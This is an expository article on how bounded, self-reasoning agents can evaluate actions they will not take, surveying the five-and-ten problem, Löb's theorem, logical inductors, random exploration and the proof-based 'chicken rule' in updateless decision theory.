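# Alternatives to randomized exploration for defining counterfactuals in bounded agents

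## Why an agent must judge actions it will not take

In decision theory, a counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if an agent took an action that it may never take. Most formal accounts of rational choice depend on such claims. The agent estimates how well each of its options would turn out and takes the one with the highest estimate, so all but one of the estimates concern actions it does not take. This causes little trouble for an agent that is outside its world, like a person playing a video game. But when the agent is a computer program that is part of the world it reasons about and can read its own source code, its estimates for the untaken actions can be undefined or absurd. An absurd estimate can even be the reason the program never takes the action.

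One remedy is for the agent to act at random now and then, so that it has evidence about every action. Random actions have drawbacks, though, and their results may differ from those of deliberate ones. Since 2010 a small group of researchers, many of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has looked for alternatives. Most of their work concerns bounded agents, which have too little computation to work out every logical consequence of what they know, including their own future actions.

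### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It cares only about money, so its utility is 5 or 10, and it should take the $10 note. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how a program that can reason about itself reaches this answer by comparing the two options.

Suppose the program is deterministic, so that exactly one action follows from its code, and suppose it has worked out that it will take the 5. To judge the 10, it might ask how probable each outcome is given that it takes the 10. Probability theory defines that as a ratio:

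P(outcome | take 10) = P(outcome and take 10) / P(take 10)

The agent is certain it will not take the 10, so the denominator, the probability that it takes the 10, is 0. The numerator is also 0, because it is the probability that the agent takes the 10 and a given outcome follows. The ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot complete the comparison.

Logic has the opposite problem of giving too many answers. In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so when A is false the statement is true whatever B is. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. For an agent that takes the 5, "if I take the 10 then I get 0" and "if I take the 10 then I get a million" are therefore both true. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives a small example where this leads to the wrong choice.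 The actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always outputs Low. A second program looks for the best action by searching for provable statements of the form "if the output is this action, the payoff is that". It starts with the payoff of 3 and happens to try Med before High. Since the first program provably never outputs Med, "if Med, then 3" has a proof, and the search returns Med rather than High.

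People seem to handle impossible suppositions better. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician in 1993, asked what would follow if the theorem were false, would have talked about non-modular elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, formal logic permits the answer that 1 would equal 2. The first answer still looks like the sensible one, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of why. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. "I take the 10" is a counterpossible for a deterministic program that takes the 5.

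Hardware can fail, so no real agent is ever quite certain of its own behaviour. P(take 10) might be one in a billion instead of 0, which makes the division possible. But the resulting value can reflect the kind of accident that would lead to the action, when the agent needs to know what the action would bring about. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, this agent should conclude that it is damaged, and it would pay a lot to be reset. It therefore undervalues the best action.

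The forum wiki entry *5 and 10* gives an everyday version of the same mistake: I optimise for money, so if I take the $5, it must be worth more than the $10, so I should take it. People do make odd predictions about options they will not take. They might say, for example, that they would have to be blind to pick up the $5. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this does a person no harm, because the absurd prediction counts against the less valuable note. The formal agent, however, can take the $5 while holding an absurd belief about the $10.

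### Conditional and counterfactual expectations

Most of the later argument depends on distinguishing two quantities. The conditional expectation, edt(a), is the utility the agent expects given that it takes action a. The counterfactual expectation, cdt(a), is the utility the agent expects if it were to take action a, according to whatever theory of counterfactuals it uses. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action with the highest edt(a). Under causal decision theory (CDT), it ranks actions by cdt(a) instead.

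The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual payoffs. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor makes its prediction before the agent chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full.

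| Choice | Box full | Box empty | edt | cdt (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × q |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

Under EDT, the choice is evidence about the prediction, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff by a wide margin. At these stakes, any predictor accuracy above 50.05% is enough to favor one box. Under CDT, the choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so taking both is better by $1,000 at every value of q. Oesterheld and Conitzer note the familiar complaint that people who follow CDT tend to leave with less money. Its defenders answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that taking both boxes is still rational for someone already standing in front of them.

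The name "causal decision theory" (CDT) is narrower than the idea behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden proposed in 2023 to rename it "counterfactual decision theory", since it recommends the option that would have a good outcome if the agent realised it. The bounded-agent literature often uses CDT in that broad sense, for any theory that ranks actions by counterfactual expectations, whether the dependence it tracks is physical or logical. In this usage, "causal CDT" means the version that tracks physical dependence.

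The two versions recommend different actions when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent using causal CDT holds the copy's probability of cooperating fixed at p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent using a theory that tracks logical dependence reasons that identical programs give identical outputs, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation, though many decision theorists do not.

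For the five-and-ten problem, CDT has one clear advantage, which is that nothing in it divides by P(a). The philosopher David Lewis, for instance, had the agent spread its probability over dependency hypotheses, each a full account K of how the things it cares about depend on its acts, and defined the value of an act as

cdt(a) = sum over all K of P(K) × utility(K and a)

This is well defined even when the agent is certain it will not take action a. Another version, built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, cuts the arrows leading into the agent's action and sets the action by hand. Someone has to supply the hypotheses and their probabilities for the first version, and the graph for the second. Soares and Fallenstein object that it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, since the agent is a large collection of transistors.

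An agent that must learn which hypothesis is true can also get stuck favoring a false one. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses: that both notes are worth their face value, and that the $5 is good but the $10 is worthless. It starts with a probability of 0.6 on the second. Then cdt(10) = 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so it takes the $5. Both hypotheses predicted that it would receive 5, so the probability stays at 0.6. The agent can keep taking the $5 forever without seeing any evidence that the $10 is good.

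### Löb's theorem

The first agents in this line of work searched for proofs about their own behaviour, and a theorem about provability decides much of what happens to them. Peano Arithmetic is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, and by coding proofs as numbers it can express statements about what it can itself prove. Write □P for "P is provable". Everything the system proves about the numbers is true, so one might expect it to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every P. Martin Löb showed that it does so only in the trivial case where it already proves P, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. In symbols:

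□(□P → P) → □P

This means that to prove P, it is enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true. This shortcut is useless for a statement about the distant stars, but it can be easy to use for a statement about the choice of a program that acts on the proofs it finds, because finding the proof may cause the choice that makes the statement true. A proof-searching agent can therefore end up taking the $5 because it accepts a spurious counterfactual, a false-looking claim about an untaken action that is true only because the agent will not take that action. The early remedy was the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take.

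### Logical inductors

A bounded agent often has to act long before it could find a proof, so it needs probabilities for logical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, such as "this program outputs 10". Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The most developed alternative is the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, a computable market in logical sentences.

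A logical inductor is a market in shares of logical sentences that no efficient trader exploits. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price each day serves as the sentence's probability that day. A theorem prover releases more proven sentences each day. An efficient trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on their prices that a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the work for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings has a floor but no ceiling over time, counting its value under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has released so far. For example, suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Once the prover had released the sentence, every further share would bring a sure 50 cents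 of profit, so the trader's gains would grow without limit while its total risk never exceeded what it spent on the early purchases.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists for any theorem prover, and gave an algorithm for it. Its prices have many of the properties one would want. If the late digits of π really are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. If some efficient procedure generates an endless list of theorems, the prices on the list approach $1, often well ahead of the proofs. (The algorithm is hopelessly slow and the guarantees hold only in the long run. Its inventors compare it to other idealised theories of induction that nobody expects to run.)

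A sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", is harder to price. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, a share pays $1, and traders profit by buying. At 50 cents or above, it is false, and they profit by selling. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold, no price would clear the market. The definition therefore admits only continuous strategies, whose orders change smoothly with the price, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. The prices of a daily series of such sentences then converge to 50 cents, or to p for any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Becoming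 more confident in the claim makes it less likely to be true, and becoming less confident makes it more likely, so your probability is driven towards 80%.

After the day has passed, anyone with enough computing power can settle the paradoxical sentence by working out what its price was. On the day itself, the price stays close to the threshold, no matter how many sentences in the series came before it. An agent's choice can take the same form. Suppose an agent looks up the price of "I take the 10" and takes the 10 only if that price is below 50 cents. Over a long run of such choices, the price on the day of choosing approaches 50 cents, so an agent built on a logical inductor cannot always predict what it will do.

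This uncertainty keeps P(take 10) away from zero only when the choice depends on its own price in the right way. If an agent simply takes the 5 every day, "on day n, I take the 5" is a theorem for every n. The prices of these theorems go to $1 and the price of "I take the 10" goes to zero, so conditioning on taking the 10 again means dividing by a number that approaches zero. Where the condition has a price of exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 by convention, which makes both "I get 10, given that I take the 10" and "I get 0, given that I take the 10" certain. They offer no guarantee about beliefs of this kind. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists them among the open problems.

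Garrabrant's forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that repeatedly takes a 5 note when it could take a 10. The agent takes whichever note has the higher conditional expectation, according to a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. That trader makes conditional bets, which the market refunds if their condition turns out false. It bets correctly that taking the 5 pays 5, and incorrectly that taking the 10 pays less. No rival has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses no money, because its first bet was correct and the market refunds the second when the agent does not take the 10. It makes the same bets the next day.

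This is a worst case, since the argument shows only that at least one logical inductor behaves this way. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent takes the 10 if the inductor respects simple logical consistency and gives probability 1 to whatever the prover has already established. This fix works in the toy problem because the agent can easily prove what each note is worth. It does not carry over to decisions where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, which are the decisions anyone would want a logical inductor for.

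### What random exploration supplies

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best in order to get data on them. Epsilon exploration does this at random, with a small probability ε. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the 5 with probability ε and the 10 with probability ε, regardless of its estimates. Otherwise, it takes the note with the higher conditional expectation.

Every action now has a probability of at least ε, so the agent never divides by zero and it gathers evidence about every action. With ε at 1%, exploration makes the agent take the $10 in about ten of every thousand rounds, whatever it expects. Garrabrant's rich trader loses its bet on the 10 each time, so it cannot keep making that bet indefinitely. The agent with the two hypotheses about the notes does even better, since a single $10 note that turns out to be good refutes the false hypothesis. In *Two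 Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the exploring agent learns to take the 10 on all but a small fraction of rounds. If it takes the 5 on 1% of them, it earns an average of $9.95 per round.

The scheme requires the agent to face similar decisions many times, because the record for today's choice consists of the results of earlier ones. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it could, it might treat the exploratory rounds as a separate kind of case and learn nothing from them about the ordinary rounds. Garrabrant's agent meets this second requirement by using pseudorandom numbers, which a deterministic program generates but an efficient trader cannot predict.

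Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rule that needs no random numbers, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The result about self-referring prices shows why this can work. If an agent that prefers the 10 takes the 5 whenever the price of "I take the 10" reaches 1 − ε, then that sentence is true exactly when its price is below 1 − ε. The price therefore converges to 1 − ε, which leaves about ε for "I take the 5".

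### What a replacement must do

A method that doesn't use exploration must assign a value to every available action, including those the agent is certain it will not take. This alone is easy, since setting every problematic conditional price to 1 would do it. But the values must also be correct, and even defining correctness is harder. In the five-and-ten problem, an outside observer can check the value of taking the 10 by replacing the agent with a program that takes it and seeing what that program receives. The agent cannot run this check on itself, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether "correct" counterfactuals exist at all, or only ones that agents invent for their own use.

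The values must also be accurate when others predict the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can foresee the agent's habits but not its random draws. An agent that usually takes both boxes and occasionally takes only one will then find the opaque box empty nearly every time. Its low average earnings from taking one box won't show what it would earn if it took one box habitually. Finally, the method should avoid needless harm. Exploring when choosing between two banknotes costs a few cents a round, but an agent that tries everything with probability ε will eventually try the actions that wreck it. Some of those are traps, whose harm nobody can undo, so the agent should not try them even once.

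## 2010 to 2015: proof-searching agents and the chicken rule

The first proposals to avoid random actions also used no probabilities. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) described an agent that evaluates its actions by proving theorems about them. It built on updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should judge an action by everything that follows from its own program producing that action, including the effects of copies of the agent running elsewhere and of predictors that have worked out what the program does. Later authors call agents of this kind "proof-based UDT".

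### An agent that proves theorems about itself

The setting has two programs, the world U and the agent A. U takes no input and returns a utility. It runs A as part of itself, and A returns an action. A has the source code of both programs, so nothing about the situation is uncertain. In the five-and-ten problem, A()=10 means the agent takes the 10, and U()=10 means the utility is 10.

Slepnev's 2010 agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length and collects theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". It then takes the action in the theorem with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, two such theorems follow from the code of U alone. Taking only the opaque box implies a utility of 1,000,000 and taking both implies 1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

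The agent takes only one action, so most of its theorems have false premises. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent could prove two different utilities for the same action. Taking that action would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, including that the action yields more than every alternative. The agent would find that theorem too and take the action, which would make a contradiction true. So if the proof system is sound (it proves only truths) and the limit on proof length is large enough, the agent finds one utility for each action.

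The weak point is the length limit. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, called it a magic constant, because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. Without a limit the agent needs some other rule for when to stop, and the obvious one is to stop at the first proof it finds for each action:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10

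def A():
    for each action a in (5, 10):
        go through all proofs in a fixed order until one
        shows "A()=a implies U()=u" for some number u
        value[a] = u
    return the action with the highest value
```

This agent can take the $5.

### The spurious proof

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the reasoning line by line. The proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA).

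1. The code of U gives a short proof of "A()=5 implies U()=5", so the agent gives the 5 a value of 5.
2. Suppose that PA proves A()=5.
3. The agent returns only one action, so PA also proves A()≠10.
4. Anything follows from a false premise, so PA also proves "A()=10 implies U()=0".
5. The agent comes across this proof before any proof that the 10 is worth 10, so it gives the 10 a value of 0.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.

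Steps 2 to 6 show that if PA proves A()=5, then A()=5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A()=5) → A()=5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A()=5 outright. Since PA is sound, the agent takes the 5.

Steps 1 and 5 require PA to prove which proof the agent will find first, not just that a proof exists, and this depends on the order of the search. If PA could always do this, the same argument with the notes swapped would also prove A()=10, and PA would be inconsistent. The danger therefore comes from the agent knowing that it would find the bad proof before the good one.

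*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and constructs a case where an agent's proof searcher leads it to a bad choice. The agent receives a proof from a separate program Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking anything else yields at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and gives the agent one if it finds it. If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes the 5. The first half of X is then true because of how U works, and the second half is true because the agent took nothing else. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent therefore takes the worse note on the basis of a valid proof.

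A searcher like Q can arise without any malicious intent. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. Any non-spurious proof that taking the 10 pays 10 must then account for that calculation, while the spurious proof for the 5 need not. A designer could reasonably have the searcher look first at actions with short proofs, and it could then find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the 5 because of a spurious proof, and that would be the correct choice.

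Probabilities alone don't remove the difficulty. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post described an agent that uses a module to estimate how likely various implications are. Action 1 in fact yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The module assigns 99% to "action 1 implies 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true. Scoring the module on how rarely it assigns high probability to false statements would not reveal the fault.

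### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, found a patch. Nesov dated it to April 2011 and worded it as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, under the name of playing chicken with the universe. The agent begins with an extra check:

```
def A():
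    for each action a:
        if "A()≠a" has a proof: return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that "A()=a implies U()=u" has a proof
        value[a] = u
    return the action with the highest value
```

This version has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so the agent can also use the oracle to find out whether a statement is provable. No real computer can do this, but Slepnev wanted to define the right choice and left efficiency for later.

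If PA is sound, the agent never acts on its extra check. Suppose PA proved A()≠10. The check would find that proof and the agent would take the 10, so PA would have proved something false. For the action checked first, 5, PA only needs to be consistent. If PA proves A()≠5, it also proves that such a proof exists. It then follows within PA, from the agent's code, that the check succeeds and A()=5, which is a contradiction.

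The chicken rule also rules out the spurious valuation. PA can prove from the code of U that taking the 10 implies a utility of 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 implies a utility of 0, it could prove A()≠10, which a sound PA cannot do. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, and the order of the search no longer matters. The Löbian argument now fails because if PA proved A()=5, it would also prove A()≠10, and the check would make the agent take the 10.

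The agent cannot make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, and PA cannot prove its own soundness. If PA could prove that the agent finds only the genuine utilities, it could also prove that the agent takes the 10 and hence that A()≠5, and the check would then make the agent take the 5. Slepnev's agent is deterministic, and someone with a stronger proof system can predict its action. The rule only prevents the agent's own system from doing so. The agent also meets a clear standard of optimality, since it takes the best action whenever PA proves a utility for each one.

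### Bounded proofs

Without an oracle, the agent has to limit both its proof search and the chicken rule's check. A proof of the agent's action always exists, because a proof can trace the program's run one step at a time. The agent can't find that proof, since it would have to include the agent's entire search. The agent only has to avoid predicting its action before it acts.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) works out how long the proofs covered by the check must be. Suppose the genuine proofs, which follow from the code of U, have length at most L. Any spurious proof the agent reaches before them also has length at most L. Combining it with the genuine proof for the same action a gives a proof that A()≠a, only slightly longer than 2L. If the agent first searches all proofs up to that length and takes any action it proves it won't take, it would find this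 proof and take a. Soundness rules out taking an action after proving A()≠a, so no spurious proof of length L or less exists. The check needs no oracle and always finishes.

The drawback is that someone must know L in advance. A commenter pointed out that this could be circular, because the length of the check is part of the agent's code, and a longer check could lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the genuine proofs don't depend on the agent's internals.

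Slepnev (2012), in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, removed the need to know L in advance. The agent finds one proof for each action, then sets L to the length of the longest one. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof of a statement of the form A()≠a, and takes action a if it finds one. Otherwise it takes the action with the best value. A spurious proof has to include the statement it proves, so it's probably longer than the source code of U. In a simple world, 10^L is then far more than enough room for the genuine proof and the resulting disproof. Nesov described the agent as accepting the first argument it finds and then defending it against any close competitor.

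Slepnev conceded in the comments that L + 1 would probably do in practice, and that 10^L mainly makes the agent easier to reason about. With either choice, the method fails if the genuine proof is long enough relative to the spurious one, as in the world with a long calculation in front of its better payout. The guarantee also depends on how the world program U is written, so replacing U with another program that returns the same value can break it. Slepnev accepted this, arguing that two worlds can return the same number and still be different decision problems.

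Nesov hoped to extend the trick to other agents. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is weak and the agent is powerful enough to simulate it. The agent works out what the predictor has done, regards the contents of the box as fixed, and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. Nesov suggested that the agent should avoid learning the prediction by taking both boxes if it proves early on that the predictor expects one-boxing. The prediction would then be unprovable for a while, but the agent could still prove the useful statement "if I take one box, the predictor expects one-boxing". Nesov left it as an open problem to show that this works. Wei Dai asked how an agent should know which parts of the world to avoid predicting, and Nesov replied that the post didn't offer a complete algorithm.

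### Looking for the best outcome first

Some versions turned out not to need the explicit check. In these, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, rather than accepting the first utility it can prove for an action. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some action leads there, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. Soares and Fallenstein use this design. The same program went wrong in their example with High, Med and Low, where it was evaluating a different program, but it does much better when it evaluates itself.

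Suppose PA proves that this agent won't take the 5. Then PA also proves, vacuously, that taking the 5 leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent checks the best outcome first, so it stops there. Either it takes the 5, which contradicts the proof, or it takes another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and soundness guarantees that it gets that outcome. A spurious proof can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway. This design still contains the chicken rule, since an action that the agent could prove it won't take would look as attractive as possible.

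*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes a related approach in which the agent proves lower bounds, such as "one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000". If the agent takes the action with the highest bound, soundness guarantees that it gets at least that much. A spurious proof that one-boxing yields at least 0 would be harmless, since it is compatible with the better bound.

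Benson-Tilsen asked what happens in general when an agent knows the order of its own search. Each agent in this analysis has an oracle. For each action, it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one that is provable. Only the action's true utility and the first utility tried matter, because the agent always keeps one of these two. If PA can prove any wrong utility for an action, it can also prove that the agent won't take that action. It can then prove every utility for the action, so the agent keeps the first one it tried.

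In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent's first guess is 1 for the 5 and 0 for the 10. If PA proves that the agent won't take the 10, the agent stores 0 for the 10. It stores either 5 or 1 for the 5, and both are more than 0, so it doesn't take the 10. A proof that the agent won't take the 10 would therefore make it true that it won't. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so the agent takes the 5. If the guesses are reversed, this argument fails and the agent takes the 10. The agent takes the 5 whenever its first guess for the 10 is lower than both its first guess for the 5 and the 5's true value.

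A designer who doesn't know the true utilities can protect the agent only by starting every action's list with the highest possible utility. If the lowest first guess is below some achievable utility, another action might be worth that much. The agent would then never take the action with the low guess, even if that action's true utility were far higher. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best result. The theorem covers agents that search in this way, with an oracle, in worlds that respond only to the agent's action. For these agents, the search order must have the same effect as the chicken rule if nothing else does.

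### The modal version and its optimality result

From 2014 on, much of this work moved to provability logic, which is propositional logic plus the symbol □. It captures the general laws that PA can prove about its own proofs. Unlike PA, it is decidable, meaning a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to translate an agent with an oracle into formulas of this logic.

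The simplest case takes three lines. Let t stand for "the agent takes the 10" and w for "the utility is 10". The agent takes the 10 exactly if it can prove that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the 5. In this world the utility is 10 exactly if the agent takes the 10. So

t ↔ □(t → w)

w ↔ t

and therefore t ↔ □(t → t).

"If t then t" is trivially provable, so t is true and the agent takes the 10. In the first formula, t and w occur on the right only inside the box, because the agent reasons about the world but cannot run it, since the world contains the agent. By a theorem of provability logic, every definition of this form has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what the imaginary agent with an oracle would do.

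The full version, modal UDT, collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome and takes an action paired with the best outcome. It has no explicit chicken step, for the same reason as the best-first agent. It has an optimality theorem for provably extensional problems, in which PA can prove that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. Each such problem has a true table of which action leads to which outcome. PA may be too weak to prove what the table contains, but it can do so with enough added consistency axioms: that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on. With those axioms, modal UDT gets the best outcome in the table.

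The theorem gives a strong enough agent for each problem, but no single agent is strong enough for all of them. For any given agent, there is an "evil" problem that punishes anyone who takes the same action as that agent and rewards everyone else. The agent therefore always loses, while a trivial program that takes the other action wins. A version of modal UDT with more axioms can also win, but it has an evil problem of its own.

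The restriction to extensional problems matters more in practice. It excludes worlds whose outcomes depend on what someone can prove about the agent, which rules out many cases where others predict the agent. Modal UDT also handles only a single agent facing a world already written as a formula. When two such agents face each other, each can fail to prove enough about the other to choose an action.

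### What the agent imagines when it imagines the other action

A sound agent with the chicken rule can never prove that it won't take the 10, so supposing that it takes the 10 leads to no contradiction. But the agent will take only one note, and it is unclear what sort of situation it is reasoning about when it supposes that it takes the other.

The answer involves the models of PA, the structures in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Nonstandard models contain all the ordinary numbers plus "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. PA proves exactly the statements that are true in every model. Because PA codes proofs as numbers, a nonstandard model can contain an object that counts as a proof inside the model but has infinitely many steps when seen from outside, and so proves nothing.

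If the agent doesn't actually take an action, it takes that action only in nonstandard models. Those models contain a "proof" that the agent won't take the action, which triggers the chicken rule and makes the agent take it. So the agent evaluates its untaken actions by considering worlds in which it has just proved that it wouldn't take them.

This is harmless in the ordinary five-and-ten problem, since the 10 is worth 10 in those worlds too, but it matters when a payout depends on provability. Suppose the 5 still pays 5, but the 10 pays 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. A program that simply takes the 10 gets 10, because PA never proves that the program won't take it if PA is sound, but modal UDT using PA takes the 5.

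The derivation again uses Löb's theorem, this time to prove the statement "if the agent takes the 10, then PA proves that it doesn't". By Löb's theorem, we can assume that PA proves this statement. It follows that PA also proves that taking the 10 pays 0. Now suppose the agent takes the 10. It searches from the best outcome down, and it would take the 5 once it reached the easy proof that the 5 pays 5. So it must first have found a proof that taking the 10 pays either 10 or 5. Either proof contradicts the proof that it pays 0, and from that contradiction PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10. This completes the argument, and the agent concludes that the 10 would pay 0.

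This mistake is worse than a spurious proof in one respect, because the agent passes every test in the theory for being well informed. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and cannot rule out either action. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms avoids this particular problem, but there is a matching problem for the stronger axioms. The chicken rule thus guarantees that the agent has a consistent answer to what would happen, but does not guarantee that this answer is correct.

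*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection to the rule. Its first issue involves an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. The agent can prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. It can also prove that if it chooses the 10, it will have pictured a 10. Supposing that it chooses the 10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The second issue replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. The agent can prove from the scans that the predictor will predict 5, but choosing the 10 implies a prediction of 10. According to the paper, the rule never applies in either case because the agent has proved facts only about something correlated with its action, not about the action itself.

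Slepnev's rule does cover these cases. A proof that choosing the 10 implies a contradiction is also a proof that the agent won't choose the 10, and an agent with an oracle would find it. Nesov's bounded check would find it too if it extends a little beyond the proofs being combined. The objection holds only against an agent that checks fewer proofs than it uses to value its actions. It does point to a real drawback, though, because a chicken-playing agent cannot have reliable scans of itself among its axioms. If the scans implied that it would take the 5, and hence not the 10, the agent would take the 10 and the scans would be wrong. The agent therefore has to remain ignorant of evidence that anyone else could use. *Two Issues* also criticizes the rule for removing one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals, and the example of the 10 that pays 0 supports this criticism.

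### Judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs

For a bounded agent, the genuine proof that taking the 10 pays 10 is short, while spurious proofs of other payoffs usually rely on a long proof that the agent won't take it. So perhaps "if P were true, Q would be true" is correct when the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not Q". This definition would apply to any statement, including those unrelated to the agent's own action, so a mathematician could use it to reason about a false theorem just as an agent could use it to reason about an action it doesn't take.

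A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed something close to this in 2011, counting an implication as silly if its shortest proof works by refuting the premise or proving the conclusion. The reply was that tampering with the proof system can make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the criterion into a Löbian trap. Any guarantee would then depend on details of how the system lists its proofs, and nobody had a theory of which details are right.

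A later counterexample needs no tampering. Taking the 5 pays 5, and taking the 10 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so an agent that took the 10 would get 10. But for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken, PA proves that taking the 10 implies getting 0, by a Löbian argument that reappears in the Troll Bridge problem. PA doesn't prove that taking the 10 implies getting anything else, so the definition selects the wrong counterfactual however large a difference in proof length it requires. The agent reasons as if its choice of banknote controlled whether arithmetic is consistent. Even if counterfactuals should depend on what the reasoner knows, the agent's not knowing that PA is consistent would explain only a failure to prove any payoff for the 10, not a proof of the wrong one.

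### Rediscoveries and remaining doubts

People have reinvented the chicken rule at least twice, in forum posts of 2018 and 2023. The 2023 version uses a device that the logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in which a statement refers to which of two proofs comes first. For each action, the agent searches simultaneously for a proof of what the action yields and a proof that it won't take the action. If it finds the second kind first, it takes the action. This combines the check and the valuation in one search, so the agent needs neither an oracle nor an advance estimate of L. The protection is also exact, in that if the shortest proof of an action's payoff has n steps, PA has no proof of n steps or fewer that the agent won't take the action. A spurious proof could still mislead the agent if it reached its conclusion by a shorter route than proving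 that the agent won't take the action. The author preferred this to random exploration because it lets the agent reason about actions that are logically impossible for it to take. Nesov pointed out that the idea was the chicken rule.

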